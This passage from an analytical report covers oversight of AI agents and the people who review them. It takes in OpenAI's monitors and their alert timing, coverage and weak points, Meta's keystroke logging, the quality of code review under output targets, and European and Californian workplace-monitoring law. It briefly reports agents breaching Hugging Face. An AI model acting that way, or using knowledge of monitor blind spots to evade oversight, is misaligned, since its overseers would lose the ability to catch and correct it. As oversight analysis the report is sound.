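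OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the second addition, which extends monitoring to more training and testing. The three arrangements differ most in who has to respond:

| | Coding agents (March) | Long sessions (July) | Training and testing (August) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Standard internal coding sessions | Internal use of the long-running model | Reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
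| Timing | Within 30 minutes of the session's end | During the session | Alert intended within 30 minutes of detection |
| Who responds | Safety and security staff | The employee using the agent | Safety, security and research teams |

The August rules for Astra, a more capable model, cover all use with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity continuously and pass possible problems to more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

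OpenAI expects staff who respond to the most serious kind of alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is sensible for tired people because a responder who hasn't investigated by then is supposed to stop the activity, whereas an engineer who approves a coding agent's request without reading it lets the agent continue. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically.

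OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI used hindsight during the investigation to improve its monitor's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, testing it on the same events overstates how well it would detect a new problem.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that monitoring a model's reasoning offers little practical protection, because finding a problem in one record is different from raising useful alerts across millions. This seems too pessimistic for coding sessions, since seven alerts a day are manageable. The objection is stronger for cybersecurity tests, where agents are supposed to attack software and the monitor has to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

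### When the user can dismiss the alert

The July monitor can pause a long session and alert the employee, who examines the session and may let the agent continue. OpenAI also made it easier for employees to inspect what the agent has done. But the employee who decides is usually waiting for the result and may be inclined to treat the pause as a false alarm.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

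OpenAI has not published how it adjusts the monitor to avoid unnecessary interruptions. If it treats the interruptions that employees dismiss as unnecessary, employees who dismiss them without reading could make the monitor interrupt less, leaving them with fewer reminders to look at the agent's work. Having someone else review a random sample of dismissed interruptions would show whether employees were right to dismiss them.

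### Gradual changes in staff judgement

Both companies' public documents suggest that they monitor for theft, sabotage and breaches of instructions or rules. Neither published description mentions tracking gradual changes in how staff judge the agents' work. The companies may do this without announcing it, and Anthropic has redacted parts of its public roadmap.

Alert systems are poorly suited to finding gradual change, because each session may look acceptable on its own. For example, an engineer might question an agent's plan in 20 out of 100 sessions in January but only five out of 100 in June. No session breaks a rule, so none triggers an alert, and the change is visible only when someone compares the two months. Even then, the drop may mean only that the agent's plans have improved.

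In its 2025 staff study, Anthropic compared the number of human turns per transcript in February and August. Central records could make it easy to repeat the count every month.

Some security tools would be actively unhelpful for this purpose. In February 2026, Anthropic listed several candidates for ambitious security research, including a system that would flag unusual activity by users and services and adapt as working patterns changed. Adapting would prevent a flood of false alarms when a team adopts a new tool. But if engineers gradually stopped checking the agent's work, the system could learn to regard that as normal too. A company that wants to detect such a decline has to compare current behaviour with a fixed earlier period. (Anthropic selected two other projects, and the list does not show that it ever built this one.)

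The monitor could also make staff less careful. Engineers who know that an AI reads every session may assume it will catch whatever they miss. They would then report fewer incidents, which could look like evidence that the agents were behaving better. The monitor would still match every employee report, but there would be fewer reports to test it against. No published evidence shows that this has happened at OpenAI. The company could check whether employees are reporting a falling share of the incidents the monitor finds.

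### Access, retention and appraisals

OpenAI limits human review mainly to conversations that the monitor flags, and describes this as a privacy protection. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether a manager can request other conversations, or whether employees find out that someone has read theirs. Anthropic says that AI will analyse its records but has not said publicly who will see the results. Its full-time employees may know more, because they can all read the unredacted roadmap.

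Neither company has published how long it keeps these records of its staff. Anthropic's roadmap had a goal about data retention, but it concerned customers' data. The right period depends on the purpose. Investigating a suspicious session may take only a few days of logs, while detecting a gradual change takes months of them. A company could keep monthly counts for each team and delete the conversations sooner. That would intrude less on individuals, but if the counts changed, nobody could check the deleted conversations to find out why.

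The documents also do not specify whether managers may use the records in appraisals. An alert from a coding session concerns a particular employee's work even when the company's instructions caused the problem, as they did for the agent that was refused access. A manager who counted alerts per person would also penalise those who use agents most or test them deliberately. Employees might then avoid difficult tasks or keep quiet about incidents the monitor missed.

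Anthropic listed continuous security vetting for people in high-risk roles, with monitoring and reporting requirements, as a candidate project, but it was not one of the two it selected. Laws in some countries limit how employers may use data from such monitoring. A company can also promise its staff in writing that security records will not affect their pay or promotion unless an investigation finds deliberate wrongdoing, but neither Anthropic's public roadmap nor OpenAI's posts contain such a promise.

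## Recording and measuring staff who work with AI

In April 2026, Meta told its US staff that it would log how they used their computers, to give AI agents examples of office work to learn from. It promised not to use the data to evaluate staff performance. Anthropic and OpenAI have made no similar public promise about their staff records.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

According to Artvoice's *Meta Is Recording Its Employees' Keystrokes And Mouse Clicks To Train AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, software on work computers logs mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and takes periodic screenshots that show what the employee was doing at the time. It runs on a list of work-related apps and websites. RTÉ reports that the list includes hundreds of websites, among them Google, GitHub and Slack. According to IBTimes Australia's *Meta Installs Software to Track US Employees'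 Mouse Movements and Keystrokes*, the programme covers employees and contingent workers in the United States. It excludes European staff, who are protected by stricter rules on monitoring.

Meta's models still had trouble with small steps such as choosing from a dropdown menu or using a keyboard shortcut. A spokesperson said in LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) that agents meant to help with everyday tasks need real examples of people doing them. Staff were told in a memo that they could help "simply by doing their daily work".

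Meta also said it had safeguards for "sensitive content", but did not specify what it would exclude. Employees need to know this before they type, because they cannot judge from a general assurance how risky it is to tell a colleague on Slack about an illness.

When staff asked how to opt out, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied, "There is no option to opt out of this on your work provided laptop." The Verge reported the reply, and Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) quotes it. Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* points out that employees agree to monitoring of their work devices when they join. That agreement is weak consent to this programme, since few people who joined before 2026 can have expected their keystrokes to train an agent.

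Several employees called the plan "dystopian" in internal messages, and Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports deep concern among those it spoke to. The timing made matters worse because Meta was about to lay off around 10% of its workforce, as TechRadar's *‘Simply by doing their daily work’* notes. In its replies in April, Meta repeated the purpose of the data and its promise not to use it for anything else.

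By early June, more than 1,500 people had signed a staff petition, and Meta made some concessions. Employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to Toohey (2026) in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request.

TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) reports that Meta paused the programme later that month, after employees' data had become visible across the company. It is unclear whether the recording has resumed. Token Runner reports conflicting accounts of whether any of the data was ever used to train a model, and still could not settle the matter in late October.

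### How the recordings could change the job

Bosworth's memo describes a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct them, review them and help them improve. IBTimes Australia reports that Meta also wants agents to learn to recognise when a person has stepped in, and to do better next time. Staff would therefore first supply examples of the work and later correct the agents doing it.

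In an invented example, Meta records a clerk who pays invoices. An agent learns to pay routine invoices from hundreds of these recorded payments. The clerk still handles the unusual ones and checks the agent's work on the rest. New recordings then contain few routine payments made by hand and many clicks on an approve button.

If most clerks approve without opening the delivery note, an agent trained on the new recordings may learn that nobody needs to open it. Because the agent must either open the note or skip it, it might even exaggerate the pattern, as Glickman and Sharot's network exaggerated a slight bias. The clerks may have started skipping the note because the agent's payments were usually right.

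It is uncertain whether Meta's recordings trained anything, so the programme is evidence only of a plan for this loop and of its first step. Anthropic provides some evidence about the last step, the change in the work left to staff, though not about agents that learned from keystrokes. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026, agents working interactively with employees worked six hours for every hour the employees did. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week.

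Staff at Anthropic responded by building tools to keep track of their agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that such "meta-work" (setting up, directing and supervising AI systems) rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Over roughly the same period, junior roles fell from 27% to 9% of technical hiring. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgement, which is sensible for a job that consists largely of review, but it is unclear where future reviewers will get practice.

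### Recording to train and recording to oversee

Training an agent and overseeing one require different records. Training a model to use dropdown menus takes many varied examples, but they do not have to show who made each selection or when, and it matters little if half are missing. Someone investigating a wrong payment needs to know who approved it, when, and based on which documents, and a gap at that point may make the rest of the record useless. The developer can delete training recordings once the model has learned from them, but oversight records need to be kept longer because a wrong payment may come to light months later.

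Keystroke logs and screenshots contain much of the information an overseer would want. A coding agent's session log does not show whether the programmer was watching, but a series of screenshots might show that the programmer had another window open the whole time. This makes the recordings tempting to reuse. After a large loss, an investigator might ask for one clerk's data from one afternoon. Later, a manager might ask which clerks approve invoices without opening the delivery note. Both requests seem reasonable and neither requires new software, but together they turn a training programme into a way of grading individual reviewers.

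Meta promised not to use the data in performance evaluations, but keeping that promise also depends on limiting who can see the data. People across Meta could apparently see colleagues' recordings in June, and a manager with that access may form an opinion of a colleague from the recordings without citing them in an appraisal.

Oversight records can easily become training data. When an employee stops an agent, the log contains both the agent's mistake and the correction, which a developer can use to train the next version. Cursor already turns its users' reactions into training rewards within hours. Such training may well improve the agent, but it also means that an employee who corrects the agent for safety is teaching it to do the employee's job. Employees who fear being replaced then have a reason to correct it less.

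An employer can make data harder to reuse by limiting what it stores from the start. For training, it can remove names and exact times before storing the data, though it must also deal with names that appear in screenshots. For oversight, the payment software can record whether a clerk opened the delivery note before approving a payment, without recording the clerk's keystrokes.

The half-hour pauses that Meta introduced also affect the two kinds of record differently. They do little harm to a training set, except that staff will probably pause for private or awkward tasks, so it will contain fewer examples of those. In an oversight record, they could leave out the incident a reviewer needs to check. The list of pauses is also sensitive, because a suspicious manager could treat it as a list of times when someone had something to hide.

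### Surveillance and resistance

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), for which its economists held 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, gives some idea of how employees react when employers introduce AI and closer measurement together. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that a department head at one company reviews every employee's hourly output each morning. An executive in the study spoke of a "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could watch everybody.

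In "top-down" automation, management picks a workflow and automates all of it. The report, as quoted in TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, finds that this approach raises fears of surveillance and provokes resistance among the experts whose help the company needs. The resistance can lead to "abandoned or fragile automations".

The passages TechRadar quotes support a weaker claim than its conclusion that the fear of surveillance harms the automations. They mention the fear alongside the experts' resistance, but attribute the failures to the resistance. The experts also had another reason to resist. One interviewee compared building the AI system that would replace them to digging their own grave. A company that stopped monitoring its staff but still planned to replace them would probably face much the same opposition.

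Some of what managers regard as resistance may be careful work. Inc. Russia describes a company that expected AI to let it hire 90% fewer people to process cases than it had planned. After the automation, two minutes were supposed to be enough to check a case, but employees still spent more than ten on some. They may have been protecting their jobs, but they may also have been finding errors that nobody can find in two minutes. Minutes per case would look the same either way, so the company would have to compare the errors caught in long and short checks of similar cases.

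Another company withdrew an agent already in use because staff opposed it. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that a third company wanted to double its expert reviewers' output with an automated approval process, and that its leaders considered offering the reviewers gift cards when they resisted. The gift cards would reward reviewers for accepting the process, whether or not they were right to accept it.

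Interviewees mentioned resistance by staff 43 times and the amount of AI output that people had to check 49 times. One interviewee could account for several mentions, and the counts do not show how many projects failed.

Anthropic interviewed only current customers, so the study excludes companies that gave up on Claude because their staff refused to use it. It therefore probably understates how often resistance ends a project. The size of this bias is impossible to estimate, because companies also drop products over price or to switch to a competitor. The sample is also unrepresentative in other ways, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the adoption of its product looks.

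Staff can also withhold information from a manager who measures them. One manager in the study complained that employees used the ten hours a week they saved with AI to walk their dogs. Few people would volunteer that they had spare time if doing so would likely raise their targets. The manager's figures would then show steady output and no benefit from AI, and the company might cancel a tool that worked.

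### A target for pull requests

A target can change how people work even when nobody cheats. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineering productivity should double within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared version.

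The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. For most calculations, they used the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. The average active developer in this group opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

The announcement seems to have had little direct effect on output, which changed by at most about 10% at that date. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of developers whose use had not changed in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with use, to roughly 1.5 times the earlier level by April 2026. The target may still have had an indirect effect by pushing people to take up the tools, but the study could not separate this from everything else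 that happened at the time. The size of the AI effect is also uncertain. Two stricter methods put the average gain at only 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level.

The researchers also looked for signs that developers had gamed the count. Splitting one change into several small ones would have been the easiest way, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. AI tools may write wordier code, so longer pull requests are not necessarily more valuable, but the evidence against simple padding is fairly convincing.

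The larger change was in review, which the target did not measure. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, and the company passed much of the reviewing to AI.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
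| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 a year later. If the shares in the table apply to both dates, the number that reviewers commented on rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

### Merges, reverts and the quality of review

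The merge rate fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and so did the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change. These figures are weak evidence that review was still working.

The merge rate is a kind of approval rate, so it can stay level while reviewers become less careful and the code gets worse. Reverts are more informative because they happen after review, but they happen only if somebody notices a defect and undoes the change instead of repairing it. An undiscovered security flaw produces no revert, and neither does code that works today but will be hard to modify next year.

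He and colleagues therefore also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. In the week after such a change, the developer responsible for it was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there, after adjusting for how busy these developers were. This check would miss fixes made by a colleague or after the first week. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The extra fixes could be repairs of old faults that nobody had found time for, or of new faults in the AI's code, and the researchers could not tell which from the company's data.

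The results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they don't measure how closely reviewers read the changes. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read every line, and a comment may be only about a variable's name. Automated reviewers may be catching as many defects as people used to, or human review may never have caught many, in which case losing some of it would do little visible harm. Planting errors, or having a second expert review a random sample of merged changes, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

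A more encouraging result comes from comparing changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on those labelled as AI-written and took about 20% longer over them. The company decided which changes got the label, and these may have been harder in ways that size does not capture. Still, the reviewers evidently did not give AI-written code less scrutiny than other code.

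The extra time was part of the company's problem, which it solved mostly by sending fewer changes to careful review. Among changes that received a written comment from a person, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The same measure for all changes peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped careful review, so a manager who tracked only the overall time would have thought the team had become faster.

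### Measures of AI use

Many employers also measure how much their staff use AI, since the tools record it automatically. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the logs showed each developer's spending on AI, how many lines of code the AI had written and how many of its suggestions the developer accepted. An employer could easily put these figures on a dashboard or use them to rank staff.

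How much staff use AI is a poor measure of their results. Between July 2025 and April 2026, average monthly spending on Claude Code at this company rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Some of the extra spending may have gone into harder tasks, but a ranking by spending would put a developer who reruns an agent ten times above one who gives it a clear instruction once.

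Employees can have strong reasons to look like heavy users of AI. Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools, and five companies in Anthropic's interviews got rid of staff who refused to use AI. Someone worried about losing their job can inflate their recorded AI use by giving an agent pointless work overnight, or by asking it for changes and then discarding them. This is much easier than doubling their merged pull requests, because no colleague has to approve the result.

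The inflated figures would also mislead anyone studying how agents affect staff. A team that accepts more of an agent's suggestions may have come to trust it more, or may have heard that management counts acceptances. An employer that wants to use these figures to detect over-reliance therefore has to avoid setting targets for them, or at least record when any target began.

Usage logs can misclassify people even when nobody manipulates them. According to the tools' usage records, 113 of the 564 developers had never used AI. But 36 of them had produced at least one pull request that the company itself labelled as AI-written, possibly with tools that kept no usage logs. He and colleagues only had to make a small correction to an estimate, but a company that dismisses people for not using AI could have dismissed some of those 36 by mistake.

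## What the law requires and forbids employers to record

Meta left its European staff out of its keystroke logging, and European employers face much stricter rules on such records than American employers do. In the European Union, the AI Act regulates AI systems according to their intended use, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what employers may do with information about identifiable people. California has no equivalent of the AI Act, but in September 2026 its governor signed several narrower laws on AI and surveillance at work.

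An employee who reviews an agent's work may deal with both the agent and a second AI system that the employer uses to evaluate the reviewer. European law can treat the evaluation system more strictly than the agent.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed by use in Annex III. The list includes AI for recruitment, credit checks and the pricing of life and health insurance. It also covers AI that makes decisions about promotion or dismissal, allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or monitors and evaluates workers' performance. An AI model that scores how carefully each claims handler reads would probably be high-risk, even if the agent that writes the claim summaries is not.

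Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not help much. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, most of the assisted participants noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, yet as a group they still picked up its bias. A provider could print a warning on the review screen and claim to have met this part of the article without making anyone more careful. A court might demand more, since oversight has to be effective, but Article 14 sets no minimum level of scrutiny and does not mention testing reviewers.

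Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, sets a different period. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

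The logs that the EU AI Act requires mainly describe what the system did. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is the only use for which Article 12 expressly requires logs to identify the people who verified the results. A deployer could therefore keep every log the Act requires and still be unable to tell whether its reviewers had become less careful.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the duties for Annex III systems, including AI for monitoring employees, now apply from 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that lawmakers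 chose fixed dates instead of waiting for technical standards, and advises companies not to plan on another extension.

The high-risk rules apply to systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore buy a tool for scoring reviewers in 2027 and use it for years without having to follow those rules. It is unclear how this exception will work for products that receive a new AI model every few months, since someone would have to judge whether each update is a significant change.

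### Ordinary agents

Most of the agents described so far would not be high-risk. Annex III has no entry for writing code, running an office shop or paying invoices. A European version of Allianz's Project Nemo would also fall outside it, because Nemo handles claims for spoiled food and the insurance entry covers life and health policies. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that some AI systems are not high-risk even in a listed field such as employment. An agent that tells staff how many days of holiday they have left is presumably one of these.

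An employer can change a system's classification by using it for a new purpose. If an engineering manager gives a coding agent's session logs to a general-purpose AI model and tells it to rank the engineers, the employer is using the model to evaluate workers. Under Article 25, an employer that gives a system a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

Article 6 of the EU AI Act exempts some Annex III uses that pose no significant risk from the high-risk category. One exemption covers AI that detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, provided it does not replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review. A tool that compares a claims team's approvals in June with those in January might qualify. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and EU law defines profiling to include the automated evaluation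 of someone's performance at work, so a tool that tracked each handler separately would probably be high-risk.

The AI Act does not oblige employers to keep traces from agents outside the high-risk category. If an invoice agent pays the wrong company, there may be no record of why, unless accounting or industry rules required one. Employers still have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, and since 2 August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system.

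### Emotions and tiredness

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. According to Legal 500, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, but its recitals say that emotions do not include physical states such as pain or fatigue. Software that detects a claims handler slowing down after lunch is therefore not inferring an emotion, while a webcam system that labels the handler irritated is. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which they take to include the rhythm of someone's typing but not the content of their messages. They also interpret the exceptions for medical and safety reasons narrowly, so an insurer could hardly claim that preventing mistaken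 payments is a safety reason.

### Employees' data under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to an agent's traces once the employer can link them to an employee, for example through the login of the handler who approved a payment. The employer needs one of the lawful bases in Article 6. Consent is usually a weak basis because employees must give it freely, and they may fear the consequences of refusing. They can also withdraw it at any time, which would distort a study of reviewers if the least careful ones withdrew. Most employers would rely on legitimate interests instead, which means weighing their need for the data against employees' interests and rights. If a law requires the employer to keep certain logs, that duty can be the lawful basis, but only for those logs.

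Under purpose limitation, an employer that collects data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Compatibility depends partly on how closely the purposes are related, what employees would expect and how the reuse could affect them. For example, an insurer might measure how long each review takes so that it can tell when its staff get tired. It could probably use the results to change the shift pattern, but using them to choose whom to dismiss would be much harder to defend.

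The GDPR's data minimisation rule limits an employer to the data it needs for its purpose. A related rule on storage requires the employer to delete or anonymise the data once it no longer needs to identify anyone. The GDPR sets no general retention period, so an employer that wants to keep data for a year has to explain why six months would not be enough.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires employers to carry out an impact assessment before they process personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people. European regulators' guidance lists warning signs, including systematic monitoring, scoring, and data about vulnerable people, such as employees. Two signs are usually enough to require an assessment, and a programme that scores reviewers would show all three of these. In the assessment, the employer must explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, and how the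 employer will reduce the risks.

Article 88 of the GDPR allows countries and collective agreements to set more specific rules for employment, with safeguards for employees' dignity and rights. In 2023, in a case from the German state of Hesse, the EU's Court of Justice held that provisions that only repeat the GDPR's general rules do not count as more specific rules. In December 2024 it ruled on a company that had used real employees' data to test new personnel software under an agreement with its works council, the body that represents staff. The court held that such agreements must also meet the GDPR's general requirements and that judges can review them fully.

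### Monitoring cases and works councils

The leading European judgment on monitoring employees' messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account for customers' enquiries. In July 2007 his employer recorded his messages for about a week, then showed him a 45-page transcript that included private conversations with his brother and fiancée. The company dismissed him for breaking a ban on personal use of its equipment.

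The court found, by 11 votes to 6, that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life. Among other things, they had not established whether the employer had told him in advance about the extent of the monitoring, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method. The court wrote that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". It directed national courts to consider how much the employer reads, how many people see it and what happens to the employee as a result.

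Employers need a stronger justification to read messages than to record that someone sent them. A monitor that reads whole sessions with a coding agent, as OpenAI's does, is therefore more intrusive than a count of approvals. But an instruction to a coding agent is usually less private than a message to a fiancée.

Germany's Federal Labour Court refused to let an employer use keystroke logs and regular screenshots to justify dismissing a web developer, because the employer had no concrete suspicion of a crime or serious breach when it started recording. Meta's software in the United States collects much the same data, though for a different purpose. In the same year, the German court also struck down a scheme for permanent, detailed statistics on the work of an insurer's claims staff, which it considered a serious intrusion that the employer's interests did not justify.

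German employers may also have to negotiate with a works council before they record anything. Staff can elect a council in any establishment with at least five permanent employees. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement (a right called co-determination) to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any technology suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so the requirement will usually cover an agent whose log shows who approved what. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. The council can also bring in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess AI.

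In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees using ChatGPT. The employees used their own accounts, and the employer could not see the records. This creates an awkward incentive not to keep records, because an employer that wants them to find out how AI is affecting its staff has to negotiate over them, while one that lets staff use AI without any records may not have to.

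### California's new statutes

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed four relevant statutes:

| Statute | Main provision | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 947 | Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone | 1 July 2027 |
| AB 1883 | Employers may not use AI surveillance to infer emotional states or collect data from the nervous system | 1 January 2027 |
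| AB 1331 | Employers may not use surveillance tools to monitor staff in workplace bathrooms, with some exceptions | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 951 | Notices of mass layoffs caused substantially by automation must describe the jobs and functions affected | 1 January 2027 |

SB 947 is the most relevant to reviewers. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers systems that produce a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement. If an employer relies primarily on such output to discipline or dismiss someone, a person has to corroborate it. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must receive written notice and can ask for a description of their own data that the system used. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

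The check may be weak, because the statute allows the person doing it to corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. A manager could compare an AI's "careless reviewer" score with the review times behind it, find that they match, and learn nothing about whether the reviewer had missed any errors. The manager may also be inclined to trust the score, and the statute does not require anyone to test for that.

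A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including evaluations and promotions, and would usually have required employers to give notice before using such a system, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Another bill would have required employers to give 90 days' notice before introducing AI for surveillance or employment decisions. A committee held it back in May 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1898* (2026). None of the four new statutes requires employers to tell staff in advance that AI will monitor their work.

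Unlike the European ban on inferring emotions, AB 1883 is not limited to biometric data, so an AI tool that searches employees' Slack messages for signs of frustration would probably violate it. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) counts continuous time-tracking as surveillance but does not prohibit it. Earlier versions of the bill went further, and National Law Review's *California Governor Signs Array of Employment Bills, Vetoes Menopause Protected Category Bill* (2026) still lists a ban on facial recognition that is not in the final text.

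The statute exempts tools that "ensure safety" without defining the phrase. National Law Review's *California Legislature Takes Aim at AI-Powered Mind Reading, But Questions Remain* suggests that the exemption may cover AI that detects tired drivers or burnt-out clinicians. It also says that employees can sue. National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance* (2026) says they have no direct right to sue but might bring penalty claims on the state's behalf. The statute's text partly supports both readings, since it gives enforcement to officials but lets employees recover a penalty. The scope may change, because Newsom urged lawmakers to refine both AB 1883 and AB 1331, according to Mondaq's *Three New California AI Statutes*.

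### A year of planted errors

Suppose an insurer has ten claims handlers who review an AI agent's proposed payments. The insurer wants to time every review, plant 50 errors a month in the agent's output to see whether the handlers catch them, and keep each person's results for a year.

In Germany, the insurer has a legitimate interest in knowing whether its reviews work, but it has to justify each part of the plan separately. The planted errors are the easiest part to justify, because the insurer cannot tell from an approval rate how many defects get through. Keeping named results for a year is much harder to justify. One month's results reveal little about any one handler, but over a year each handler would see about 60 planted errors, enough for the insurer to tell careful handlers from careless ones and rank them individually. If the insurer only wants to know whether review is getting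 worse, it can keep monthly team totals for the year and delete the names after a few weeks.

Timing every review is also risky, given the Federal Labour Court's decision on claims staff. The insurer could instead time reviews only in certain weeks, or only for the cases with planted errors.

Before it starts recording, the insurer has to do an impact assessment and tell the handlers what it will record, why, who will see the results and when it will delete them. It does not have to reveal which cases contain planted errors, though even a general announcement may make handlers more alert than usual. Anthropic hid the purpose of its permission experiment from the testers it recruited, but a German employer would find it hard to justify doing the same to its own staff.

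The insurer also needs the works council's agreement. The council might insist on team-level results, restricted access and a promise not to use the data for discipline. Even if the council accepted a year of named results, the GDPR's limits would still apply. The AI Act would probably add no requirements if ordinary software only compared each handler's answer with the correct one. But if an AI model rated the handlers' diligence, the system would probably be high-risk. From December 2027, the insurer would then have to tell the handlers and their representatives about the system before using it, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs.

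In California, the insurer could carry out most of the original plan. Federal labour law generally requires employers to bargain with a union over monitoring that could lead to discipline, but the insurer would not need to negotiate with staff who have no union. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which covers larger businesses, would require the insurer to tell handlers what it collects, why and for how long. The insurer could collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate, and might have to carry out a risk assessment. Keeping named results for a year is not forbidden in itself, but the insurer could not use AI to infer frustration from handlers' faces or messages.

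If the insurer wanted to dismiss a handler after 1 July 2027 for missing planted errors, it would have to decide whether SB 947 applied. The statute excludes databases and calculators, so a plain list of missed errors may not count as an automated decision system. A program that turned the list into a diligence score probably would count. If the insurer relied primarily on that score, someone would have to corroborate it, perhaps by reading a sample of the handler's other reviews. In a dispute, if the handler showed that the insurer had used such a system, the insurer would have to prove that it had followed the rules or had not relied primarily on the system.

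A Californian union can agree to waive SB 947 if its contract explicitly says so and provides other protection from algorithmic management. If replacing the handlers with an automated reviewer led to a mass layoff, SB 951 would require the insurer's layoff notice to list the functions it was automating. The law applies to sites with at least 75 employees and layoffs of at least 50, according to GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), so laying off a team of ten would not trigger it alone.

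### Keeping enough to explain a failure

Deleting data early protects handlers' privacy but can make a failure impossible to explain. Suppose the German insurer discovers in November that it paid a false claim in March. If it deleted its logs after six months, the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems, it can't find out who approved the payment, which summary they saw or which version of the agent wrote it.

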